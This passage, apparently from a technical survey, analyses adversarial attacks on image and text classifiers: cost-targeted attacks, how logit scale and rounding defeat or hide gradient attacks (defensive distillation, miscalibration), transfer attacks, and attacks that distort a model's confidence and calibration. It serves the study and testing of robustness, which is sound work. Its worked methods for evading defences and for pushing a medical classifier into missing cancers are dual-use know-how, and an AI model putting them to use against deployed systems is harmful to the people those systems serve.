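The networks had an advantage against one of the three attacks, random-target PGD, because Xie and colleagues had trained them on almost exactly that attack, with the same ε. The networks had not been trained on the maxi-min attack, which may explain some of its lead. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks are a poor way to raise costs on networks like these, but they did not run the same comparison on networks with other training.

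The experiment did not include an ordinary untargeted attack for comparison. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, a strong untargeted attack at ε = 16/255 reduced accuracy to 6.3% on the plain ResNet-152 and 7.5% on the denoising version. If the errors fell evenly across the wrong classes, a maximum-probability defender's average cost would be about 18 per image. That is higher than under the maxi-min attack on any of the three networks, even though the untargeted attack used no knowledge of the costs. The two attacks are not directly comparable, since the untargeted one had full access to the ResNet-152 networks and was optimised more carefully. But the result makes it doubtful that maxi-min was the most damaging attack available against the maximum-probability rule.

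The large effect under that rule also depends on the cost matrix. With a cost of 200 for missing a sensitive image, the attack ends where each insensitive class is about 5.5 times as probable as each sensitive one. With a cost of about 38, it ends where all 1,000 classes are equally probable. Below 38, it ends where each sensitive class is more probable than each insensitive one, so a completed maxi-min attack would tend to make a maximum-probability defender raise false alarms instead of missing sensitive images.

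Research on defences gives another reason not to rely on one cost matrix. Xin and colleagues compared defences for one CIFAR-10 class under two sets of costs. When three particular errors had costs of 1, 1 and 10, Zhang and Evans's method had a lower robust cost than a simple reweighted smoothing method (2.78 against 4.21). When the costs were 1, 1 and 2, with a different class as the costliest error, the smoothing method had the lower robust cost (1.27 against 1.70).

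Hartnett and colleagues divided the classes into sensitive and insensitive at random, to avoid grouping similar ones together. This probably made high-cost errors easier to cause. If one breed of dog is sensitive, most of the similar breeds are insensitive, so a small change to the image can lead to a cost of 200. In the tumour example, the classes most like a carcinoma might be other malignant tumours, and confusing them would have a much lower cost.

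The perturbation limit may also be too large. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* shows that images attacked at ε = 16/255 can contain visible parts of objects from other classes, and questions whether a limit that large makes sense for ImageNet.

### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison on newer networks. Research on unequal costs has mostly turned to defence, including work by Xin and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues.

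The closest later test, by Jeanneret and colleagues on species classifiers, showed a similar trade-off between the number of errors and their severity. Unlike the 2019 experiment, it included untargeted PGD as a baseline. The results support the general idea of attacking costs directly, but the test used a different objective and did not examine calibration or the minimum-cost rule.

Anyone repeating the test now would have many more networks to choose from. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 robust ImageNet networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, which tests them with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, a quarter of the limit used in 2019. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested one of the newer networks, a small ConvNeXt, on a sample of 1,000 images. The network classified 75.0% of the clean images correctly, 56.1% under 100 steps of PGD and 53.6% under AutoAttack.

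Calibration may again make only a modest difference on adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* that these networks had lower ECE and were less overconfident than an ordinary network, though they had only a few to test. An ordinary network might need a temperature much further from 1, which would change more decisions under the minimum-cost rule.

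At the smaller perturbation limit of ε = 4/255, random targets would be too weak a baseline for a new test of the maxi-min attack. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, random-target attacks at this limit succeeded on no more than 0.5% of images, while untargeted attacks on the same networks cut accuracy from about 70% to between 39% and 47%.

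## How the scale of the logits affects the search for an attack

In the ImageNet test, raising the attacker's temperature from 1 to 1.124 changed the cost of the targeted attacks by at most 0.02. Much larger changes in the scale of the logits can make an attack fail almost completely, even though they don't change which class the network gives the highest probability. The gradient explains both effects.

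### The gradient at temperature T

If the attacker divides the logits by T before softmax, the cross-entropy objective for a target class t becomes

log p_T(t|x) = z_t/T − log[exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

The weights on the logits are the earlier ones divided by T, with the probabilities also taken at temperature T. Grouping them by rival class gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

∇ log p_T(t|x) = (1/T) Σ_{k≠t} p_k (∇z_t − ∇z_k)

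With two classes, the sum has a single term, (p_k/T)(∇z_t − ∇z_k), and T affects only the positive factor p_k/T. PGD uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic it takes the same steps at every temperature. An attack on a two-class tumour classifier would therefore produce the same altered scan whether or not the attacker calibrated the network.

With three or more classes, T also changes how much weight each rival of the target gets. The share of rival k is

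w_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j/T)

and the whole gradient is (1 − p_t)/T times ∇z_t − Σ w_k ∇z_k. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on the strongest rival, which gives the same direction as the margin loss. At a high temperature the rivals get equal weight.

Take the earlier scan with a probability of 0.7 for carcinoma, 0.2 for the target benign class and 0.1 for the second benign class.

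| Temperature | Share of carcinoma | Share of second benign class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 1.124 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Raising the temperature T from 1 to 1.124 shifts 2.5 percentage points of weight from carcinoma to the second benign class, and most pixels still move in the same direction. A pixel can change direction only if the step that helps the target against carcinoma hurts it against the second benign class. For the harm to decide the direction, it must be more than 7 times as large as the help at T = 1, and more than 5.6 times as large at T = 1.124, so only pixels with a ratio between 5.6 and 7 change direction. The maxi-min attack is more sensitive, because a new temperature can reverse its whole step, as in the earlier example.

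The factor (1 − p_t)/T has no effect on PGD in exact arithmetic, but it matters when a computer rounds small numbers. In a targeted attack, it is close to 1/T at the start, when the target is improbable, and shrinks as the attack succeeds. In an untargeted attack, the corresponding factor is (1 − p_y)/T, where y is the true class, and it is tiny from the first step if the network is extremely confident. Extreme confidence should therefore obstruct untargeted attacks mostly before they succeed and targeted attacks mostly afterwards.

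### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a scale that defeated attacks is a defence from 2015. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a network in four steps:

1. Train a first network with its softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities.
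3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Put the second network into use at a temperature of 1.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to gradients that had shrunk by a factor of 10^30.

Carlini and Wagner traced the small gradients to large logits. A network trained at temperature T = 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, to compensate for their division by T. They measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. When the operator then sets the temperature to 1, these large logits enter softmax without being scaled down.

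For the tumour scan with logits 3 and 1, distillation at T = 100 would give logits of about 300 and 100. The probability of malignancy would then be exp(−200), or about 10^−87, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The derivative of a probability p_t with respect to its logit is p_t(1 − p_t), so it would also round to zero. Several attacks of the time worked from the final probabilities, and a zero gradient gave them no direction in which to change the input.

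Computing log p_t directly from the logits avoids this problem for a targeted attack, because the weights are then close to +1 on the target and −1 on the true class. It doesn't help an untargeted attack, whose weights are all still close to zero.

In the original experiments with distilled networks on MNIST, attack success fell from 91% at a distillation temperature of T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's attacks against distilled networks, which use the margin between logits, reached the target on 100% of images. Carlini and Wagner repeated the original experiment with their attack and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed.

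They conclude that distillation adds almost no protection, though their results vary by dataset and target. For random targets on MNIST, the largest pixel change averaged 0.18 with distillation and 0.16 without it. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average from 0.013 to 0.023 for random targets but lowered it from 0.0092 to 0.002 for the easiest target. The conclusion still holds, because even 0.023 is only about six of the 255 brightness levels.

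Dividing the distilled network's logits by T before the attack fixed one older method, the optimiser that Szegedy's team had used. It did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Replacing probabilities with logits is not always enough either. One attack that picks pixels by their effect on the logits failed on distilled networks because it treats all logit changes as equally important. It rejected a pixel if changing it raised the target's logit by 10 but raised that of a very unlikely class by 15, and such rejections were more common when the logits were larger.

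Carlini and Wagner also got around the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. All of them transferred once the target class's logit exceeded every other logit by 40 on the ordinary network. A margin of 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

### Apparent robustness from miscalibration

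A developer can produce the same effect without distillation, even unintentionally. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues used a language model that classifies Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They made one version overconfident and another underconfident by changing only the temperature. They then ran untargeted attacks such as TextFooler, which finds the words that matter most to the prediction and replaces them with similar ones.

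All versions of the model agree on the label of any given review, so an altered review that fools one version also fools the others. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the search. The table gives accuracy under three attacks. For the "recalibrated" rows, the evaluator made a copy of the model with a new temperature fitted by likelihood, attacked the copy, and tested the altered reviews on the unmodified model.

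| Version of the model | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (97% average confidence) | 17.8% | 20.4% | 31.4% |
| Overconfident (99.98%) | 54.4% | 59.3% | 37.7% |
| Overconfident, recalibrated | 17.8% | 20.5% | 31.4% |
| Underconfident (50.00007%) | 21.0% | 25.2% | 31.2% |
| Underconfident, recalibrated | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| Underconfident, direct temperature search | 17.8% | 20.9% | 31.4% |

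On AGNews, a set of news articles in four classes, making the model overconfident appeared to raise its accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 31.6% to 84.8%. Recalibration removed the whole gain.

Raina and colleagues say that extreme confidence gives the search a noisy signal. With two classes, much of that noise probably comes from rounding. TextFooler ranks words by how much the prediction's confidence falls when they are removed. In exact arithmetic, confidence always increases with the gap between the two logits, so the ranking should be the same at any temperature. However, the average rank correlation between the original and the overconfident version was only 0.29. If the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1 both with and without a word, the attack cannot distinguish that word from others.

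Some training methods create this problem by accident. One recent form of adversarial training rescales every training gradient to the same length, and this step raised the model's average confidence to almost 100%. The model's accuracy under TextFooler seemed to be 56.5%, but it was 18.4% after recalibration. Standard training with the rescaling step, but without adversarial training, gave 47.2% before recalibration and 18.8% after. For models trained without the step, recalibration changed accuracy under TextFooler by at most 0.03 percentage points, which agrees with the earlier argument about mild changes of temperature.

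This time, transferred examples did not expose the weakness. The rescaled, adversarially trained model was 52.5% accurate on reviews altered to fool the original model, close to its 56.5% under direct attack. Text attacks of this kind usually stop as soon as the label changes, so their examples may have too small a margin to transfer. Carlini and Wagner needed a logit margin of 40 for their examples to transfer.

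### Why underconfident models needed another search

Recalibration failed on the underconfident version because of a smaller case of the same problem. The evaluator fitted the temperature T by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps. At a confidence of 50.00007%, the likelihood barely depends on T. By a rough calculation, plain gradient descent with those settings would lower T by less than 0.0001, while restoring the original confidence would require a T of around one millionth. The average confidence after the attempted recalibration was 50.00004%, so the search had made no progress.

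Raina and colleagues suggest instead that the right temperature is hard for gradient methods to find because it lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. The flat likelihood seems the more direct cause, since that range would be easy to search if the slope were steep enough.

To solve this, they stopped fitting the likelihood and instead searched for the temperature T that minimizes accuracy under attack. They used the Brent–Dekker method, which narrows an interval by comparing values and needs no gradients. This brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.8%. The method is slow because the evaluator has to run an attack at every temperature tried, whereas recalibration needs only the model's outputs on ordinary reviews. Against a commercial service, it would also require many similar queries, which the service might notice and block.

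Underconfidence hindered the attacks on film reviews much less than overconfidence did, even though it left them few distinct confidence values to work with. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so an average confidence of 50.00007% is only about a dozen steps above an even split.

The scale of the logits also affects model inversion, in which the attacker tries to reconstruct what a network learned from its training data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that raising the temperature from 4 to 35 increased the success rate of this attack from 29% to 84%.

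### Training at a high temperature

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained image classifiers at temperatures of up to 100 and attacked them at a temperature of 1. This setup is defensive distillation without the second network. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Training temperature | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
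|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

Attacking at T = 1 probably weakens the gradients, because the network has learned logits that suit a temperature of 100. Xuan and colleagues argue that it keeps the gradients at full strength, and they interpret the PGD results as a real gain in robustness. But a network that really resisted small changes would also resist other attacks with the same limit, and at T = 100 one such attack lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points, while PGD lowered it by less than one.

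The last column is not a reliable measure either. Xuan and colleagues' version of Carlini and Wagner's attack was already weak on the ordinary network, where it left 19.2% of images correctly classified and PGD left none. The rise from 19% to 37% could include some real robustness. Running PGD on a copy of the network that scored 37%, with its logits divided by 100, would largely settle whether it does.

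Raina and colleagues applied that kind of control to film reviews. They trained a model at T = 200 and recalibrated it before the attack. Accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same training at T = 1, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. High-temperature training may therefore help a little, though the gain here was 8 points rather than 90.

### Floating-point error in the gradient

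Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out when rounding does the most harm. A computer rounds exp(−λ) to zero once λ exceeds 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. If the true class leads every other logit by more than the limit for the precision in use, the gradient of an untargeted cross-entropy attack is exactly zero.

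Software commonly computes the weight on the true class by subtracting 1 from its probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to exactly 1 when the true class's logit leads by more than about 17, so the weight becomes zero. When the lead is between 17 and 103, the attack still raises the other logits but no longer lowers the true class's logit.

These limits would fit the sudden jump in Xuan and colleagues' results. If the typical lead were about 10 for a network trained at T = 1, it would be about 100 at T = 10, just below the 32-bit limit, and 300 at T = 30, far above it.

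The remedy is to multiply the logits by a factor c before computing the loss. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the part of the gradient that matters most is proportional to

c · (1 − p_max)

where p_max is the network's confidence after the scaling. The rounding error has a fixed upper bound, so its relative size is smallest where this product is largest. A small c makes the first factor small, and a large c makes the second one exponentially small, so the best value lies in between.

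With two classes, we can solve for the best c. The product is largest when c times the gap between the logits is about 1.28, which corresponds to a confidence of 78%. For the distilled tumour classifier with a gap of 200, the attacker should divide the logits by about 156. The 78% is the confidence at which rounding does the least damage, and is unrelated to how often the network is right. The attacker has to recalculate c at every step because the gap keeps changing.

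In the analysis of a targeted attack that has not reached its target, however, the relative error keeps falling as c grows, so the best choice is the largest c that does not round the target's probability to zero. Nearly all the weight on rival classes then usually falls on the strongest one, as with the margin loss. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so this part of the theory has not yet been tested experimentally.

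The table gives accuracy under 100 steps of PGD for some of the networks they tested, with AutoAttack's much longer evaluation for comparison.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Scaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.2% | 53.9% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial weight perturbation | 63.2% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
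| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 29.2% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 93.7% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 92.7% |

The network trained with neural level sets is the clearest case of a misleading scale. Ordinary cross-entropy barely lowered its accuracy from the 81.3% it reaches on clean images, but any of the losses that correct for scale lowered it to between 40% and 45%. On most of the other CIFAR-10 networks, the scaled loss lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points more than cross-entropy did, and on MNIST the difference was less than 0.3 points.

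Rounding may not explain those smaller gains, although Yu and colleagues present it as the core defect of cross-entropy. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than ordinary ones, so rounding removes little of the gradient. Scaling by the gap between the two highest logits also concentrates the attack on the strongest rival class near the decision boundary, where the gap is small and c is therefore large. The margin loss does the same and brought a similar gain on many of the CIFAR-10 networks. Repeating the unscaled attack in 64-bit arithmetic would show how much of the difference comes from rounding.

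The exact value of c hardly matters. An earlier version of the loss divided the logits by the gap at every step, and its results on the CIFAR-10 networks with a pixel limit were within 0.2 points of the new version's.

### Random scaling as a defence

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) defends a classifier by multiplying its logits by a new random number at every query. The defence targets attackers who cannot access the weights and instead try small changes to the input, keeping those that lower the score of the correct class.

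Suppose a change to the input reduces the benign class's lead over the malignant class from 2.0 to 1.9. If the random factor is 1 for the first query and 1.2 for the second, the lead appears to rise to 2.28, so the attacker discards a useful change. The random factor never changes the predicted label, so the operator loses no accuracy when the classifier picks the most probable class. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the defence improved robustness against one strong attack of this kind by up to 80%.

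Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence, which multiplies the logits by a random factor, does not stop attacks that use only the label. They also tested attackers who average over repeated queries, and found that the defence forced them to make many more queries. An attacker who sees the probabilities of at least three classes should need fewer. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the random factor times the difference between the two logits, so dividing one such difference by another cancels the factor, as in the DLR loss.

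Fixed distortions are easier to beat. Dashtbani and colleagues broke an earlier defence that gives the attacker's loss a wave shape. Their attack reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, which raised success rates by more than 35%.

### Saturation in transfer attacks

Targeted transfer attacks benefit from a large lead for the target class's logit on the surrogate, but cross-entropy saturates before they get one. *Logit Margin Matters* shows how early this happens. With two classes, a lead of m gives the target a probability p_t = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The factor 1 − p_t, which scales the gradient, is already down to 0.0025 at m = 6 and is about 2 × 10^−9 at m = 20.

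The remedy is to divide the logits by a temperature T inside the attack's loss. If progress stalls when the target logit leads by 6 without scaling, it should stall at a lead of 6T with scaling, so T = 5 would let the lead grow to 30. At very high temperatures, all the rival classes get nearly equal weight, and in an ImageNet network their combined contribution to the gradient is close to zero. This leaves only the gradient of the target logit z_t, so the target-logit loss is approximately the limit for large T.

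A small gradient cannot by itself stop an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, so something else must contribute. The change in the rivals' shares may be one cause, and momentum may be another. These attacks add earlier gradients to the current one before taking the sign, so large early gradients can outweigh tiny later ones unless the attack rescales each gradient first.

The effect on success rates is large. Weng and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images for 300 steps at ε = 16/255. The table shows how often another network predicted the target.

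| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 36.1% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
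| Target-logit loss | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% |

The best temperature depends on the surrogate, and VGG-16 needs a higher one than the other two. The benefit of a higher temperature grows with the number of attack steps. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rate at T = 5 was 6 percentage points higher than at T = 1 after 20 steps and 35 points higher after 300. The choice of target class matters even more. When the target was the class with the second-highest predicted probability, the success rate was 77.4% at T = 1 and 91.3% at T = 5. When it was the least likely of the 1,000 classes, the rates were 7.0% and 58.8%.

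The advantage of T = 5 over the target-logit loss disappeared against a real service, Google Cloud Vision. Attacks with T = 5 reached the target on 15 of 100 images, and attacks with the target-logit loss reached it on 16.

The follow-up paper from 2024, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, tries to avoid choosing a temperature for each surrogate. It divides the logits by

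(z_max − μ) / (σT)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the image's logits and T is fixed at 2. Averaged over sixteen networks, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, success was 34.8% with the target-logit loss, 37.3% with cross-entropy at T = 5 and 37.8% with the normalised version. The largest gain over T = 5 for any surrogate was 1.8 points. When the attack also mixed in features from other images, the new loss raised the average over ten networks from 75.4% to 80.6%, though one of the ten was the surrogate itself. These are the developers' own comparisons, and the 2026 transfer benchmark found no such gain for the 2023 refinements.

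The "logit calibration" in both papers is only this rescaling, and it may well make the probabilities less accurate. A temperature of 5 would probably leave an ImageNet classifier badly underconfident, because the network in the 2019 test needed only 1.124. Raina and colleagues use "calibration" in its usual sense, since they fit T to make the true labels as likely as possible. Recalibration helped their attacks because it happened to bring the logits back to a scale at which the search works.

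### What a robustness test should vary

Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation adjust the temperature of the copy under attack. Calibrating that copy is the minimum and takes little compute, but it can fail without warning, as it did with the underconfident models. Sweeping the temperature over several orders of magnitude, above and below 1, is safer. The evaluator should count an image as broken if an attack at any temperature succeeds, and should score the result on the unmodified network with the operator's temperature and decision rule.

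Four other things are worth varying:

- **The loss.** At least one attack should use a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, such as DLR.
- **The arithmetic.** If accuracy under attack falls when the evaluator switches from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, rounding was protecting the network.
- **The number of steps.** Temperatures that look alike after 20 steps can be far apart after 300.
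- **The attacker's access.** Carlini and Wagner advise trying adversarial examples from an ordinary network, made with a large margin. An attack that sees only labels is also useful, because no change of temperature affects it under the maximum-probability rule.

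## Attacks on a model's confidence and their effect on calibration

Some attacks leave the predicted class alone and change only its probability. Monitoring the classifier's labels doesn't reveal these attacks, because its accuracy stays the same. But they can change later decisions that use the probability, such as those made by the minimum-cost rule or by a rule that sends uncertain scans to a doctor.

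### Changing the decision without changing the top class

The two-class scan with logits of 3 for benign and 1 for malignant has a malignancy probability of 0.12, just above the minimum-cost threshold of 1/11. If an attacker widens the gap between the logits from 2 to 2.4, the probability drops to 0.08 and the operator treats the scan as benign. If the patient has cancer, the attack raises the realised cost from 0 to 10. An audit of the most probable class would record the same error before and after the attack, because that class is benign in both cases.

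An attacker can cause a false alarm by lowering a model's confidence that a scan is benign. For example, raising a benign scan's malignancy probability from 0.05 to 0.12 causes a false alarm if the threshold for flagging scans lies between those values.

With three classes, an attack's effect on the decision depends on which class gains the probability that the top class loses. Suppose a scan has probabilities of 0.80 for the first benign class, 0.12 for the second and 0.08 for carcinoma, and an attack moves it almost to a tie at (0.46, 0.46, 0.08). Under the earlier costs of 10, 3 and 1, either benign prediction has an expected cost of 1.26 and carcinoma has 2.76, so the operator still predicts a benign class. If the scan had started at (0.80, 0.08, 0.12), the same kind of attack might move it to (0.47, 0.06, 0.47). Predicting carcinoma would then have an expected cost of 1.59, against 4.76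 for the first benign class. Only the second attack changes the decision from benign to carcinoma, although confidence falls by about the same amount in both cases and ECE would hardly differ between them.

### Four calibration attacks

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo describe four attacks on a model's confidence. The network must predict the same class, k, for every altered image as for the clean image.

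- **Underconfidence attack:** minimise p_k − max_{j≠k} p_j, the lead of the predicted class over its closest rival. The minimum is a tie.
- **Overconfidence attack:** minimise 1 − p_k.
- **Maximum miscalibration attack:** lower the confidence of every correct prediction and raise the confidence of every wrong one. The attacker needs the true labels for this.
- **Random confidence attack:** draw a target between 1/K and 1 for each image, then raise or lower the confidence towards it. The resulting values look less suspicious than extreme ones but carry little information.

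The main experiments use Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs. It tries a change to the image and keeps it if the objective falls and the predicted class stays the same. The white-box versions use PGD.

The maximum miscalibration attack can raise ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. To see why, score each correct prediction as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and compare that score with the confidence. Gaps within a bin can cancel but never add up to more than their total size, so ECE cannot exceed the average gap. A wrong prediction has its largest gap, 1, at a confidence of 1. A correct prediction has its largest gap at the lowest confidence the top class can have, which is 1/K. The average is then

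(1 − q) · 1 + q · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

For a three-class tumour classifier with 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.70. For a network with 100 classes and 88% accuracy, it is 0.99, because confidence can fall to 1/100 instead of 1/3. A defender could easily exploit an attack that reached the limit, since low confidence would perfectly identify the network's correct predictions. Attacks with a small ε remain well below the limit.

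### Results on ResNet and ViT

Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives the ECE before and after each attack.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
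| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

These networks make few errors, so most of the damage comes from lowering the confidence of correct predictions. The overconfidence attack reduced ECE in four of the six cases, the same four in which the network's average confidence had been below its accuracy. In three of those, the attack brought average confidence closer to accuracy. The attack can still be harmful, because the few wrong predictions also became more confident. For the tumour classifier, ECE could improve after an attack even as more cancers are missed.

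The attacks need few queries. The maximum miscalibration attack took a median of about 42 against the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images with a confidence near 90%, a 10-point decrease took 8.5 queries on average and an attempted 10-point increase took 36.5. Near 80%, the figures were 6.5 and 9.8. The probability scale explains part of this difference. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% changes the logit gap by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4.

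Obadinma and colleagues describe ε = 0.05 as a low level of noise at which the attacks already work well. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels, more than the limit of 8 that most CIFAR studies use.

Detectors built for ordinary attacks do worse on attacks on confidence. On CIFAR-100, the SpectralDefense detector separated normal Square Attack images from clean ones perfectly, but its score (the area under the ROC curve) was only 52% against the overconfidence version, where 50% is guessing. Another detector, based on Mahalanobis distance, scored 78% against that version. Both detectors did much better against the white-box overconfidence attack, scoring 94% and 97% respectively.

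These attacks keep the predicted label fixed only on the network they target. Obadinma and colleagues also used PGD to make images that lower the ViT's confidence, then gave them to an ensemble that averages the ViT and the ResNet. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.64, but its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.05. With an ECE that low, accuracy must also have fallen to about 64%, so the attack must have changed many of the ensemble's predicted labels. A network can therefore have a low ECE under attack because its accuracy fell along with its confidence.

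### Certified bounds on calibration

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, look for the worst calibration that any attack up to a given size could cause. They build on randomised smoothing, which can guarantee that, for any perturbation of an image up to size R, the predicted label doesn't change and the confidence stays between l and u.

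Their first bound is on the Brier score, here the average squared difference between a prediction's confidence and its correctness (1 or 0). Since the labels cannot change, correctness is fixed, and the worst case puts every correct prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

worst Brier score = (1/N) [ Σ_correct (1 − l_n)² + Σ_wrong u_n² ]

Suppose a test set has two predictions. The correct one can have any confidence from 0.72 to 0.85, and the wrong one any from 0.60 to 0.75. The worst Brier score is (0.28² + 0.75²)/2 = 0.32. No smaller upper bound is valid for these limits, but an attacker might still be unable to reach it, because the limits can be wider than the range of confidences an attack can produce.

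ECE is harder to bound than the Brier score because it groups predictions into bins. Suppose a correct prediction has confidence 0.72 and a wrong one has 0.75. Both fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where their gaps partly cancel, and the ECE is 0.235. If the wrong prediction's confidence drops to just below 0.70, the two fall in separate bins and the ECE rises to about 0.49. The worst case for the Brier score is therefore not the worst case for ECE. Emde and colleagues search for the worst case with a mixed-integer program, which assigns each prediction a bin and a confidence that fits both the bin and the limits. A solver finds an approximate answer within minutes. Its answers were up to 0.2 higher than those from gradient ascent on a smooth version of ECE, but the solver can stop below the true maximum, so the result estimates the bound without guaranteeing it.

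The table shows the estimated worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are for networks trained further on images altered to worsen either the Brier score or the ECE. R is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

| R | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversarial training | Trained on Brier attacks | Trained on ECE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
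| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

A guarantee that the expected calibration error will stay below about 42% would be of little use to an operator. The figures also exclude every image whose label the method cannot certify, and these make up a large share of the test set at larger radii. On ImageNet, the extra training improved the results by only 1% to 2%.

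For cost-based decisions, the bounds on individual scans may be more useful than the bound on the average. If smoothing guarantees that a scan's benign probability stays at or above 0.92, its malignancy probability cannot exceed 0.08, so no attack within the perturbation limit can push it over the threshold of 1/11. This holds only if the operator bases the decision on the smoothed probabilities.

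Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Like calibration's guarantees, this one holds on average over ordinary inputs, so an attack can break it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) reports that conformal methods can become unreliable under attack, which has led researchers to develop robust variants. Emde and colleagues also mention work that applies conformal prediction to certified classifiers to get certified sets.

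### Networks trained to resist attack

Adversarial training is designed to protect labels, but it might also protect confidence. Emde and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks under four white-box attacks that leave the label unchanged. The table gives the calibration error, measured with bins of equal size, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, robust |
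|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 20.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Lower the true class | 18.8% | 23.5% | 47.2% | 11.6% |
| Raise the true class | 2.5% | 21.8% | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| Lower the predicted class | 11.9% | 25.6% | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| Raise the predicted class | 5.2% | 11.9% | 23.7% | 0.9% |

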